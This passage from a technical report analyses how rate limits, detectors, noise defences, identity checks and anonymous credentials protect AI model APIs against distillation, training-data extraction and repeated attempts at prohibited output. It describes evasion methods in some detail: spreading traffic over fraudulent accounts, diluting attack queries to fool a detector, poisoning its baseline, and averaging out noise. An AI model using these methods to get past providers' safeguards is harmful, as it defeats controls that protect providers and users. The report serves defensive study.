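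The number of queries an attacker needs varies most when recovering training data, because a model may reproduce one passage word for word on request and another almost never. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) measures this with a definition adapted from cryptography. An API gives a set of passages *s* bits of protection if an attacker needs at least 2^*s* queries, on average, to obtain any particular one of them. If the easiest passage to obtain appears with probability *p* per attempt, then *s* = −log₂ *p*, which is zero when that passage appears every time.

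Measured in bits, a rate limit adds little protection. Cutting an account from 4,000 requests per minute to 60 makes extraction 67 times slower, which adds about six bits. If an attacker would accept any one of *M* protected passages, the task becomes easier by up to log₂ *M* bits. For a million passages, that is up to 20 bits, far more than the lower rate limit added.

The next table compares these targets with the others, assuming one account and no limit except the one on requests.

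| Target | Queries | Time at 60 per minute | Time at 4,000 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with 0 bits of protection | 1 | immediate | immediate |
| Simple classifier (2016) | 650 to 4,013 | 11 to 67 minutes | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Distillation, small set | 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Distillation, large set | 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 4.2 hours |
| Passage with 20 bits | about 1 million | 12 days | 4.4 hours |
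| Passage with 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 136 years | 2 years |

An attacker may be able to extract a whole book from a model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, nearly verbatim passages of copyrighted books from commercial models, and gives the number of queries and the cost for each book. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 text tokens. The entry tier for Claude Opus 5.5 allows 400,000 output text tokens per minute, so if a model reproduced the novel readily, this limit would delay the attacker by about 20 seconds.

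Liu, Evans and Xiong also tested defences, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B and a collection of books as the protected text. With up to 2^32 queries, an attacker could extract 20% of passages from the original model. Further training, partly to discourage verbatim copying, reduced this to 0.4%, and adding API limits reduced it to 0.03%. It is unclear what the API limits capped, because the paper describes a cap on how many text-token probabilities the API reveals but supports it with results on the number of attempts. The results seem to strongly support combining limits with training, though a cap on queries alone might achieve less.

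The results on repeated attempts show that attackers can recover more text with more queries, up to a point. In a test on web pages, the model chose each text token at random from its 40 most likely candidates. The share of passages that an attacker could recover with near certainty rose with the number of attempts but levelled off at about 1.5%, even with 100,000 attempts per passage. Most other passages contained at least one token outside the top 40, so the model could never produce them under that setting.

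### Whether fewer queries make a worse copy

A limit that doesn't stop distillation might still leave the attacker with a worse copy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, with Llama 3.3 70B as the target and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the student. They trained students on the target's answers to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, then measured average accuracy on six public tests.

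The simplest method, which trains the student directly on the target's answers, produced students with accuracies of 60.7%, 61.1% and 60.5% as the budget grew from 100 to 10,000 queries. Of the three other methods tested at every budget, one gained 0.6 percentage points over that range and two lost accuracy, one of them falling from 61.7% to 56.3%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a provider would have gained nothing by cutting an attacker's budget to a hundredth.

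That reading is probably too pessimistic about limits. The student was already a capable model, and the benchmark doesn't report the student's accuracy before the extra training. The student may have learned almost nothing at any query budget, in which case the flat results don't show that 100 queries are enough to copy a model. A better test would start with a student that clearly lacks some ability and measure how many queries it needs to acquire that ability.

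The same benchmark tested three defences that alter answers to make them less useful for training. With 1,000 queries and three extraction methods, the effect on student accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.6. Jiang tested nine defences, including paraphrased, shortened and partly incorrect answers, with the number of prompts fixed at 10,000, and only one made a large difference. Removing the reasoning and returning just the final answer cut the student's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%, but did not lower its programming score. This defence harmed legitimate users even more, because the target's own mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang did not test rate limits, so the study doesn't show whether allowing fewer prompts would have made the weaker defences more effective.

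Libon and colleagues varied the attacker's query budget when they tested a defence that changes how the target picks its words so that a student model learns less from them. The attacker had 5,231 mathematics problems. At the defence's three mildest settings, doubling the number of queries restored almost all of the accuracy the student would have had without the defence. At these settings, the defence therefore does little more than double the number of queries this attacker needs. At 60 requests per minute, the attack takes about three hours instead of an hour and a half, and at 4,000 per minute, two and a half minutes instead of a little over one.

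### Finding the attack in ordinary traffic

A realistic limit seldom stops extraction by itself, so much depends on the delay *d*. A single extraction query often looks like an ordinary question, and a detector therefore has to find a pattern across many of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries with batches of past ordinary traffic. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than 95% of the differences between ordinary batches. Because this threshold comes from ordinary traffic alone, the detector needs no examples of attacks.

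The team tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries, and diluted the attack to imitate someone who hides among other traffic. The detector caught every batch in which attack queries made up a quarter or more of the total. It caught 93.7% of batches when attack queries made up 10%, and 59.0% when they made up 5%. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches.

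This result depended on large batches. On five of the combinations, the detector caught 74.4% of attacks at a 5% share with batches of 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% with batches of 100.

The need for a large batch changes the harvest formula. Suppose a detector must see *W* queries from an account before it can judge, and the provider then takes another *e* minutes to review the alarm and close the account. The delay is *W*/*r* + *e*, and the harvest becomes

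```
H ≤ m × (b + W + r × e)
```

When a detector needs a full batch of queries to check, lowering the rate limit reduces only the number of answers an attacker collects during review, because the detector also takes longer to fill its batch. With a burst of 100, a batch of 1,500 and an hour for review, one account can get up to 5,200 answers at 60 requests per minute and 3,400 at 30. Even at a very low limit, the attacker can collect 1,600. Someone copying a simple classifier with 650 queries would finish before the detector had a full batch. The provider can fill batches sooner by pooling traffic from several accounts, but an alarm then applies to the whole pool, and someone still has to work out which accounts caused it.

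An attacker can also choose queries that more closely resemble ordinary traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong tested this, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The detector also relies on clean records of past traffic. When 5% of those records were attack queries, it raised false alarms on 62.7% of ordinary batches, so a slow attack that goes unnoticed for long enough could corrupt the detector's baseline for normal use.

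Liu and Dong tested the detector again as part of the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, and it did much worse. It caught every batch from an attack that built its questions from templates and follow-ups. But it caught none from an attack that used a general pool of questions, mostly real users' requests, even though those batches contained only attack queries. The batches held just 50 queries each, which probably made detection harder. Still, the contrast suggests that the detector picks up unusual questions and has little evidence to use when someone copies a model by asking normal ones.

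### Repeated attempts at prohibited output

Someone who wants prohibited output may need only one success. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
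| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to *n* × *p* while that chance is small. Halving the number of attempts therefore helps about as much as halving the safeguards' failure rate. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, the provider can allow only ten attempts to keep the attacker's chance of success no higher than 1%. An account with a limit of 60 requests per minute can make those ten attempts in ten seconds.

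A daily cap has the same weakness over a longer period. If an attacker gets 100 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after one day and 95% after 30 days. The cap is useful if the provider acts on the failures in the meantime. These attacks should be easier to notice than distillation because the safeguard can log every attempt it blocks. If the provider removes the account after a delay *d*, the attacker gets at most *b* + *rd* attempts, and a short delay limits that number far more than a modest cut in the rate does.

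The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of succeeding and that attempts are independent of each other. Real attempts often violate these assumptions.

Some models, at least under certain settings, always give the same answer to the same input, so repeating a failed request doesn't help. More attempts also don't help when the chance of success is exactly zero, as it was for the passages that needed a text token outside the top 40.

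Using an average for *p* overstates the chance of success when *p* varies between requests. Suppose half of all prohibited requests have a 1 in 500 chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is 1 in 1,000, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts. The true chance for a randomly chosen request is 43%, because more attempts don't help with the half that can never succeed.

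Attackers who learn from their failures create the opposite error, because their later attempts have a better chance than the first. Liu, Evans and Xiong proved a bound that covers this case for training data. If no attempt ever has a chance above *p**, whatever the attacker has learned by then, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts can't exceed 1 − (1 − *p**)^*n*. The proof doesn't depend on what the attacker is after, so it also applies to prohibited output. A provider should therefore use the success rate of the best attack it can find, because a rate measured on first attempts will make the limit look safer than it is.

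### Raising the price of each query

A provider can make attackers do more computation for each query instead of capping the number of queries. One method is proof of work, a puzzle that takes a computer effort to solve but is easy to check. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) required users to solve a puzzle before they could read the model's answer, and adjusted the difficulty for each query. Attackers had to do up to 100 times as much computation, and regular users up to twice as much.

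Under a rate limit, an attacker who doubles the number of accounts halves the time an attack takes. Proof of work has the advantage that if each query's puzzle takes *c* units of computation, an attack of *N* queries takes *cN* units however many accounts the attacker has. This holds only if the puzzle's difficulty depends on the query alone. If difficulty rises with an account's past use, the attacker can lower it by spreading queries over new accounts.

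Computation is cheap, so the puzzles add little to the cost of an attack. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 queries, each requiring a puzzle that takes 100 seconds on one processor, and a processor costs five cents an hour to rent. The puzzles add about $14 to an attack that already costs $200 in API fees. A puzzle hard enough to deter this attacker would probably be intolerable for customers, even if the customers' version were 50 times easier.

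*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes attacks harder by making each answer less informative. It applies to APIs that return a score for each possible answer, such as a classifier's categories. When the provider suspects an account, it chooses how accurate that account's answers should remain, and the method calculates how much random noise to add to the scores. A wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers but keeps access.

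Because the noise has a mean of zero, an attacker can reduce it by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the answers. This divides the variance of the noise by the number of queries, so reducing it to one-sixteenth takes 16 queries. Wang and colleagues proved that no other way of combining the repeated answers guarantees a better result for a single input.

The defence was tested on an image classifier, with the noise set so that the classifier kept 75% of its normal accuracy. Without the defence, an attacker's copy reached 60.5% accuracy.

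| Queries per image | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 60.4% |

An attacker therefore needs about 16 times as many queries to make an almost undamaged copy, though Wang and colleagues consider a copy usable at four to eight times as many. The attacker had 25,000 images, so at 60 requests per minute on one account, the attack takes 4.6 days with 16 queries per image instead of seven hours with one. The provider can also keep the noise for each image the same, so that identical queries always return identical scores. With that change, 16 queries per image produced a copy with 50.3% accuracy, no better than with one query.

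The team also tested the defence on a language model answering multiple-choice questions. Without the defence, 12,042 queries improved three smaller models by 3.1 to 7.0 percentage points. With the noise at the 75% setting, the smallest model still gained 2.3 points, but the other two ended up slightly worse than they started.

Wang and colleagues describe their defence as a way to raise an attacker's costs and recommend combining it with rate limits, which restrict how often an attacker can repeat a query. Their proof covers recovering the scores for one input and doesn't set a minimum cost for copying a whole model. A student model trained on thousands of different noisy answers averages out some of the noise without repeating any query. In the image test, this recovered roughly 40% of the accuracy that the noise had removed. The method also hasn't been extended to free-form text, which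 most language model customers buy and most distillation uses.

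## When one attacker holds many accounts

Under a per-account limit, an attacker who splits a campaign among 20 accounts finishes 20 times sooner. How well the limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account, which depends on the limit key. The keys that are hardest to duplicate tend to treat many honest people as one caller or require everyone to reveal who they are.

### What a second identity costs

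| Limit key | How an attacker gets another | Innocent users who share one |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rents a proxy, which forwards traffic through someone else's connection | Everyone in an office or university; on some mobile networks, thousands of phone customers |
| API key | Creates one in the account's settings, free and in seconds | Every visitor to an application that uses the key |
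| User account | Registers another email address and sometimes another phone number | Families and colleagues who share a login |
| Organisation | Signs up again under a new name, usually with a new means of payment | All of a company's staff and all users of its applications |
| Payment method | Uses a virtual card number or a stolen card | Departments that pay with one company card |
| Verified person | Forges, steals or rents an identity document | Nobody in principle, but people without accepted documents lose access |

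A limit on each API key gives no protection if a customer can create more keys, which is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to count by organisation. Network addresses can be almost as easy to multiply. Under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, a home connection usually gets a block of at least 2^64 addresses, so a limiter has to count the whole block as one caller.

An attacker may also control many organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran fake personas on more than 20 dating apps through a "fleet of throwaway organizations". The personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

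Many people can also share one account. Anthropic found that a reseller had opened an account with a randomly generated email address and used it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A limit on such an account restricts all its users together, and the provider can't easily tell which of them did what.

Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, after John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur proved that if the members of a network know each other only through messages and no central authority certifies their identities, one member can always pass as several, except under conditions that a real network could hardly meet.

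The network might, for example, require every identity to solve a puzzle that takes all the power of an ordinary computer. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest computer the network accepts can still pass as ten members. The network also has to test all identities at once, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and create as many identities as they like. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem, since a large enough group of false members can vouch for more.

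An AI provider is a central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out an effective per-person limit. But most providers check email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards instead of certifying that each account belongs to a different person. Other companies issue these, and one person can have many of them.

### The documented campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic reported another campaign, in which operators affiliated with Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

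OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a third case, which began in early July 2026 and targeted the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they answer. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

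| Campaign | Accounts or users | Exchanges or prompts | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
| Moonshot alone | "hundreds" | over 3.4 million | more than 3,400 in total |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 in a day |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 in two days |

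All of these figures come from the attacked companies and cover only the accounts they found. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected, so the average of four may mix separate operations. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

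Even if the counts are somewhat off, these averages are far too low for an ordinary per-account limit to restrict these accounts. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 messages every working day sends about 440 a month, so an account with 670 exchanges over a whole campaign doesn't stand out by volume. At 60 requests per minute, a single account could make all 670 in just over 11 minutes. A limit that noticeably restricted users who sent four prompts in two days would make the service useless to everyone.

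However, an average can hide large differences between accounts. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Moonshot's accounts averaged more than five times the overall figure, and the other accounts averaged fewer than 600 exchanges each.

How much a limit would have achieved depends on how the exchanges were spread across accounts. Suppose the provider had capped every account at 1,000 exchanges in total. If all 24,000 accounts made about 670 each, the cap would have blocked nothing. If instead 23,000 accounts made 100 each and the remaining 1,000 made 13,700 each, the cap would have cut the total from 16 million to 3.3 million, a reduction of 79%. But the attacker could have undone that reduction by spreading the traffic more evenly, since 24,000 accounts could make up to 24 million exchanges under the cap. To restrict an attacker who spreads exchanges evenly, the cap has to be below the average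 per account.

Anthropic's request limits can't explain why Alibaba's campaign needed thousands of accounts. The campaign targeted Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, for which the entry tier now allows 1,000 requests per minute, or 1.44 million a day. At that rate, three accounts would have been enough for the busiest day. The limits on text tokens would have raised that to only six accounts if answers averaged 1,000 tokens.

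Spend caps may have mattered more. If each exchange cost two cents, the busiest day cost about $60,000, and a month at that pace would have used up the $500 monthly caps of 3,600 entry-tier accounts. That is close to the reported 3,500, but partly by luck, since the real cost per exchange and the accounts' tiers are unknown. Fear of bans is another likely reason for using so many accounts, because an attacker with thousands loses little when the provider closes one.

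Anthropic's description of the campaign supports this. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000 accounts and relied on disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In the earlier campaigns, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to Just Security.

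### Resellers and shared subscriptions

An AI company can buy access to thousands of accounts through resellers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, but a grey market of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", resells access there. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and also use API keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests from its other customers, so even a correct judgement about one account reveals little about who is behind it.

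Some of the harvested data comes from people who have no part in the copying. Anthropic says that operators of proxy services often save their users' conversations and sell them to AI companies without the users' knowledge. Each user may have asked only ordinary questions and stayed well within any reasonable limit, so even a perfectly enforced limit per person wouldn't reduce this kind of harvesting much.

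In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of text tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies emphasised that distillation itself is a legitimate technique, and that the alleged abuse consists of coordinated extraction, misused accounts and attempts to get around providers' controls.

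The advisory describes several ways around per-account limits:

- The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. A subscription has a fixed price on the assumption that one person uses it, so sharing also makes each answer cheaper.
- They sent requests through aggregators, which offer many providers' models through a single API and automatically obscure the data that identifies the user. The provider may then be able to count only the aggregator's total.
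- When a provider blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another, for example from the provider's own API to a cloud company that hosts the same model.

The agencies recommend that providers monitor three signals. The first is an account that goes to maximum usage as soon as it opens, since most honest customers start by testing. Providers should also compare usage with the type of subscription: someone who works eight hours a day can't personally use an allowance around the clock. The third signal is traffic on the scale of a large company from an account that doesn't belong to one. (The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.)

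These signals would probably catch careless resellers and heavily shared subscriptions. They would have done little against the campaign that OpenAI described, whose users averaged two prompts a day. They can also be triggered by honest customers, such as a small company that launches a popular product or a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight. The signals are a better reason to look for links between accounts than to close one.

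### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals an API key gets access to an account that has already passed every check. The account has its owner's payment details, good record and high limits, so measures against new accounts don't affect it. Security companies call the theft of access to language models "LLMjacking".

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for stolen credentials. In some cases the charges exceeded $100,000 a day, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that the thieves also use the stolen access to set up proxy services. A victim's account can therefore supply the same grey market as fraudulent accounts.

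Losses of this size are possible within published limits. A thief who uses Claude Opus 5.5 at the full input and output rate limits of Anthropic's Scale tier runs up charges of $115,200 a day. Anthropic's largest customers, on its Custom tier, have no monthly spend cap unless they set one, so the accounts most valuable to a thief can also have the least automatic protection.

A thief who spreads requests over time can avoid these alarms. Anthropic reports that suspected members of the ShinyHunters group stole AI keys during several intrusions and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. At a steady 60 requests per minute, a thief could send about 1.8 million requests in three weeks, which could look like ordinary growth in a busy company's account.

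Thieves can also find many keys without breaking into anything. One of the same criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

The best limit against a stolen key is set by the owner, who knows how much each program should use. The bookshop's reply program might need 2,000 requests on a busy day. If its key stops working at 5,000, a thief gets at most the requests the program hasn't used, even though the bookshop's account allows 4,000 requests per minute. The owner can also restrict where requests come from, if the provider supports this, and replace keys regularly so that old copies stop working.

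### Making new accounts less useful

A provider can reduce the value of extra accounts by raising their price or by lowering what each one yields. If an account costs the attacker *c* and yields *h* answers before the provider closes it, the accounts add

```
c / h
```

to the cost of each answer. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $5. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would then have cost $120,000, or three-quarters of a cent for each exchange. At four prompts per account, by contrast, the cost would be $1.25 per prompt. An attacker who operates like that probably has accounts that are almost free, or uses them for other things as well.

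**Low starting tiers** reduce *h*. Anthropic places some new organisations in an Evaluation tier, below its standard limits, and raises their limits automatically as they build up a usage history. Suppose a new account may send 100 requests a day and the allowance doubles every week. The account can send 700 requests in its first week and 10,500 in its first four. With a fixed allowance of 800 a day, it could send 5,600 and 22,400. The starting tier therefore cuts the harvest by 88% if the provider finds a fraudulent account within a week, but by only 53% if detection takes four weeks. Attackers can also weaken the measure by opening accounts long before they need them and sending harmless traffic to build up a history.

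A low starting tier may prevent honest companies from launching a product on a new account. It also makes the advisory's first signal less reliable, because many more honest newcomers will reach the maximum on their first day.

**Identity checks** increase *c*. If a check raises the price of an account from $5 to $50 and each account yields 700 answers, the account cost per answer rises from 0.7 cents to about 7 cents, more than the two cents assumed above for the answer itself. Checking only some types of account moves attackers to the others. Anthropic found that attackers most often exploited the routes meant for education, security research and start-ups, and strengthened its verification for these routes. OpenAI also improved its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

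Identity checks can't prevent a real person from lending or selling a verified account. They also exclude people without the right documents and give the provider a record linking each user's legal identity to everything they ask.

**Limits on linked groups** give one allowance to all accounts that seem to belong to the same party. According to Anthropic, for example, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. If the provider links all 20 accounts in an attack and limits them as one, the attack takes as long as it would with a single account. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

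Mistakes in linking can affect many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its method links 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also 1% of the honest ones. It will link 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 9,760 honest ones, so almost a third of the linked accounts will be honest. That error rate is too high for bans. It is more tolerable for a shared limit, because most small customers would never reach the limit and the others could appeal.

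**Sharing between providers** helps against attackers who split their traffic among several companies. The agencies recommend that AI developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare findings. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, and OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Shared network addresses and disposable emails go out of date quickly because attackers can replace both. Payment details and patterns in the prompts probably stay useful for longer, but payment details are especially sensitive if a match is wrong.

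### Anthropic's October 2026 defences

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure seems to refer only to the model's reasoning, not to everything distillers collect, since Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

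The measures fall into three layers, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

1. Anthropic restricted access to the reasoning of its newer models, with stricter rules for API accounts created after 31 August 2026.
2. It installed classifiers that check requests in two stages and block attempts to extract reasoning. Their false alarm rate is below 0.1%.
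3. It made repeated attempts more expensive. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after their attacks began. At 60 requests per minute, an attacker can send 7,200 requests from one account in two hours, a twelfth of what they could send in a full day.

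The reported figure covers all the measures together, so it doesn't show how much the tighter usage limits contributed. They were probably not the main cause. The figure measures a fall in extracted reasoning, and the first two layers prevent extraction directly, while a usage limit only reduces the number of attempts. The figure is also somewhat uncertain because Anthropic can't count extraction that it fails to detect.

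Protecting the reasoning makes each answer less useful for distillation, but not worthless. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Distillers who can get only summaries still have a reason to collect millions of answers, so limits on volume still matter.

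The charge for blocked requests, like other small fees, is a weak deterrent when an attacker sends only thousands of them. Before one of its larger campaigns, an AI company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past the protections. At two cents each, those tests would have cost about $240. The charge becomes a serious expense at millions of blocked requests a day, if the attacker pays with their own money rather than a stolen card.

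The defences also had drawbacks. Anthropic turned away trillions of text tokens of paid traffic, some developers had to update their software, and legitimate users now pay for the few requests that the classifiers block by mistake. If the false alarm rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 blocked.

### Limiting people without identifying them

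A limit on each verified person is the hardest for an attacker to get around by opening more accounts, but with ordinary accounts it also lets the provider keep a complete history of what each person asked. Cryptographers have developed credentials that can enforce the limit without revealing who made each request. Someone proves their identity once and receives a fixed allowance. When they use it, the provider learns only that some qualified person has allowance left.

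Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) proposed one such system in *Privacy Pass*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a standard version in 2024. An issuer checks a user and signs several single-use passes. One version uses a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign a pass without seeing it.

In simplified form, the issuer has a public key (*N*, *e*) and a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number, modulo *N*. The user picks a random serial number *s* and a random disguise *r*, and *H* is a public function that scrambles the serial number:

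```
user sends:        H(s) × r^e      (mod N)
issuer returns:    H(s)^d × r      (mod N)
user divides by r: H(s)^d          (mod N)
```

The result is the issuer's signature on *s*, although the issuer has seen only a disguised version. To make a request, the user sends *s* with the signature. The service raises the signature to the power *e*, confirms that the result is *H*(*s*), and checks that nobody has used *s* before. Even if the issuer and the service are the same company, the pass itself doesn't reveal who received it.

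If the issuer gives each verified person 100 passes a day, nobody can make more than 100 requests a day with their own passes. Passes should expire, or an attacker could save them up for a large burst. One pass per request is a poor measure of how much computation a language model uses, so a service might instead require one pass for every 1,000 text tokens, but long requests would then need many passes. The IETF draft *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* replaces these passes with one credential that its holder can present a fixed number of times. Each presentation includes a tag calculated from the holder's secret and a counter. Reusing a counter value produces the same tag, and the service refuses repeated tags.

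Rate-limiting nullifiers, a method that Ethereum developers designed for anonymous messaging, go further and penalise anyone who exceeds the limit. Each user registers a disguised form of a secret number *k*, often with a deposit. For each permitted request in a period, a formula turns *k*, the period and the request's place in the allowance into another number *a*. Together *k* and *a* define a straight line:

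```
y = k + a × x
```

With each request, the user sends one point on the line, whose *x* value depends on the content of the request, and a tag that identifies the line without revealing *k*. The user also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they are registered and calculated the point correctly without disclosing anything else. One point doesn't reveal *k*, because infinitely many lines pass through it. If the user tries to use the same place in the allowance twice, the service gets two points on one line and can calculate *k*.

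Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3. A request with *x* = 2 reveals the point (2, 13), and a second with *x* = 5 reveals (5, 22). The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so *k* = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real systems use enormous numbers and modular arithmetic. Once the service knows *k*, it can remove the user and take the deposit.

Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin applied this method to paid AI services in *ZK API Usage Credits* (2026). A user deposits money once and then sends anonymous requests, each with a proof that the deposit still covers the most the request could cost. After answering, the provider returns a signed refund for the unused part. If each request could cost up to 50 cents but actually costs 10 cents, a $10 deposit allows only 20 requests without refunds but 96 with them. Ordinary limiters use the same reserve-and-refund approach for answers of unknown length, but here the provider doesn't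 know whose balance it is changing.

Requiring only a deposit protects the provider from unpaid use but doesn't limit how much of the model someone can copy, because a distiller can make as many deposits as they can afford. To cap the query budget, the issuer has to give credentials to verified people. Even then, someone who uses 20 of 100 daily passes could sell the other 80 to a reseller. Users also aren't fully anonymous if their network address or the text of their prompts reveals who they are.

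Anonymous credentials also interfere with detection. A provider that can't link requests can't group them by account, notice that one customer keeps testing a safeguard, or close the account behind a distillation campaign. It can still examine each request separately and look for unusual patterns across all anonymous traffic, where an attack is easier to hide. The provider therefore has to rely more on the limit for each person, which probably has to be low. At 100 requests a day per person, an attacker would need the allowances of 30,000 verified people to match the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign.

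## Keeping one limit across many servers and entry points

A large AI provider runs many gateways, often in several countries, and each one receives only part of a customer's traffic. A single limit holds only if the gateways combine their counts quickly enough. An account can also reach the provider's models in several ways, such as direct requests, batch jobs and agents, and each may have its own allowance.

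### Full limits and fixed shares

*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) described the problem for network traffic. A provider with ten hosting centres wants to hold one service to 100 megabits per second in total. If every centre enforces the full 100, the service can reach 1,000. If every centre enforces a tenth, the total stays within the limit, but the service gets its full 100 only when its traffic divides evenly among the centres.

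Traffic seldom divides that evenly. Suppose ten gateways split a limit of 60 requests per minute, so that each admits six. A customer sends 60 requests in a minute, and the provider's load balancer distributes them at random. On average, the gateways will refuse about nine of them, because some gateways will receive more than six. If a program sends all 60 over one open connection, they will all reach the same gateway, which will admit only six.

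Raghavan and colleagues divided a total limit of 5 megabits per second into fixed shares for ten web servers across North America. When demand moved to four of the servers, the shares of the other six went unused. They then let the limiters exchange estimates of demand and move the allowance to where the traffic was. The servers could then use the full limit, with occasional bursts above it. In a larger test, the same method kept traffic close to a limit of 50 megabits per second across 490 limiters, and the messages between them used less than 3% of that amount.

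A limiter of this kind can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, because information about demand takes time to travel. Torre, Chang and Wang encountered this problem in *Distributed Rate Limiter* when they rebuilt another of the 2007 methods. Traffic peaked near 20 megabits per second against a limit of 10. They concluded that the limiters acted too late, because the true rate was already above 10 by the time the estimate reached it. They made the limiters start dropping traffic at 90% of the limit when traffic was rising, and drop more of it above the limit. The rate then settled at about 10.4 megabits per second.

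Both teams mostly used traffic that slows down by itself when the network drops some of it. If an attacker keeps sending at full speed, the overshoot on an API could last longer.

### Two requests for one remaining place

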